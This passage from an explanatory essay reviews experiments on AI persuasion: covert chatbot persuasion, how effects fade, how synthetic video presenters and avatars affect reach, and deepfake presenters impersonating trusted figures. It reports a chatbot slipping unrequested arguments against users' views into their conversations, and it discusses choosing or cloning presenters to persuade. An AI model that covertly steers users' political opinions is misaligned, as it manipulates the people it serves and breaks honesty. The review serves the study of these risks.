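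Timing may also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, but people in the covert group could have heard the argument weeks before the final survey. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, twice the estimate for the whole group. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

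The covert group was slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, but did not trust it significantly less. A platform could therefore lose users before it measured a drop in trust.

Unlike the chatbot, a broadcaster doesn't have to wait for viewers to raise a subject, and it can spend three minutes on basic income instead of slipping in a sentence or two, so the result may understate what a bulletin could do. But the chatbot argued against each user's view, while a bulletin has to take one side for everyone and will often tell viewers what they already think. Participants were also paid to keep using the chatbot, whereas viewers can stop watching. Neither the 0.034 nor the 0.36 is therefore an estimate of what eight weeks of AI bulletins would achieve.

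What does carry over is the importance of reach. For a whole population:

average change = share of people who watch × change in each viewer

If 2% of a country watched a bulletin that moved each viewer's opinion by 7 points, the country's average opinion would move by 0.14 points. That could matter in a very close vote, but it is much smaller than the 7 points an experiment would show.

The evidence that repeating the message increases its effect is weak. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no clear sign that covert persuasion built up over time. In the deepfake experiment that Petrova describes, a second viewing further damaged Nancy Pelosi's reputation among Americans but did not make the fake speech more believable.

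A persuader may also have to repeat a message to preserve its effect. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A daily bulletin suits this kind of repetition if people watch it regularly.

### Volume, languages and borrowed authority

A synthetic presenter could still increase persuasion by reaching more people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than its effect on each person. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may catch people's attention in a social media feed when text would not.

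Suppose 1,000 people read a post that moves each of them by 7 points, for a total of 7,000 points. A video version that moved each person by 9 points would raise the total to 9,000 with the same audience, or to 27,000 if it attracted 3,000 people. Most of the increase from 7,000 to 27,000 would come from the larger audience.

Cheap production makes it easier to try many videos, as covert networks already do, but doesn't guarantee viewers. Researchers could measure how much a synthetic presenter adds to reach by posting the same script many times as text, as a video with captions over pictures, and as a video with the presenter, then counting how many people stopped to read or watch each version. If the captioned video drew as many people as the one with the presenter, the presenter would have added nothing to reach.

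Translation could expand the audience further. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes how voice cloning and lip synchronisation let the same synthetic tutor teach online courses in several languages. It also reports an experiment in which 447 people learned as much from AI-generated teaching videos as from human-made ones, although they slightly preferred the human instructors. This suggests that synthetic presenters can convey information competently, but it doesn't show that they can change political opinions. The experiment also compared production methods, not languages. Translation may help a broadcaster only by letting more people understand the bulletin.

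Choosing the right presenter could make a video more persuasive. In *More than scientists*, a study of climate videos, characteristics of the speaker and setting explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated the same viewer felt after different videos. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. Wording features, such as length and focus on the future, explained only about 3%.

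The study probably underestimated the importance of what people said, because a computer can count words without measuring the quality of an argument. That may explain why the result seems to contradict the evidence that the script matters most. The study also compared videos with each other, so a large share of the variation could still amount to a small difference in persuasion. It gives a reason to care about who appears in a video, but it doesn't show that video is more persuasive than text.

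Producers of AI videos can choose a presenter's age and setting to suit the audience, or clone someone viewers already trust, as in the fake Enrique Acevedo warnings. But an experiment with talking avatars suggests that a famous face doesn't always help.

### Presenters that can answer back

A synthetic presenter that talks with viewers could combine video with the advantages of conversation. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to either speak with one of four avatars about sustainability, type to a text chatbot, or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Conversations lasted at least five minutes. Both before and after, participants chose between products with more or less packaging in four categories, such as soap and snacks.

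| Condition | Extra sustainable choices out of 4, compared with no conversation |
|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg avatar | 0.61 |
| Beluga whale avatar | 0.49 |
| Emma Watson avatar | 0.48 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | 0.40 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 |

All four avatars changed people's choices, and the text chatbot did not. The chatbot is most comparable to the unnamed woman, because both had a neutral persona and similar instructions. The four avatars' effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that famous faces were more persuasive than an unknown one.

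This is the strongest evidence here that a presenter can add to AI persuasion, but the effect was narrow. None of the avatars significantly changed support for climate policies or willingness to donate or share information. The shopping choices were also hypothetical. Two months later, only the whale group still made significantly more sustainable choices than the group with no conversation. By then, half the participants had dropped out, and some had spoken with their avatar again.

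The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the face, because people with an avatar also heard a voice and spoke aloud, while those with the chatbot only read and typed. Talking aloud for five minutes may simply make people think harder about packaging. Trust doesn't explain the result well. The Thunberg avatar had the largest effect, but differences in perceived credibility accounted for almost none of its advantage over the chatbot.

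Other experiments show that AI can persuade people by voice, without a visible presenter. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism. Opinions moved towards whichever side the AI argued, and further when it argued for feminism. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who spoke with an AI changed their views more than a comparison group did, but they could also read a transcript as they talked. Neither study shows that speech persuades people more than text does.

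*Future You* (2025) came closer to separating the effects of text, voice and face, and found no clear advantage for a face. People talked with an AI version of their older self by text, through a clone of their own voice, or through an avatar made from an aged portrait. According to Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, the three versions had similar main effects. But the experiment was meant to make people feel more connected to their future selves, and a political argument might work differently.

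*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an avatar to an existing voice AI. Researchers could use a similar tool to give two groups the same script and voice but show only one group a face. If they also tested a recorded bulletin with and without a face, they could see whether a face helps more when people can reply. They should measure opinions again a month later and record how many people in each group chose to continue.

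Broadcasters would still have to build a working interactive presenter and get people to talk to it. Mirage's avatars were poor at listening, and a presenter that ignores an objection may be worse than one that can't hear it. Velez and colleagues also found that political subjects rarely come up when people use AI for their own purposes. An interactive newsreader could raise these subjects itself, but viewers who only want the headlines may not stay to discuss them.
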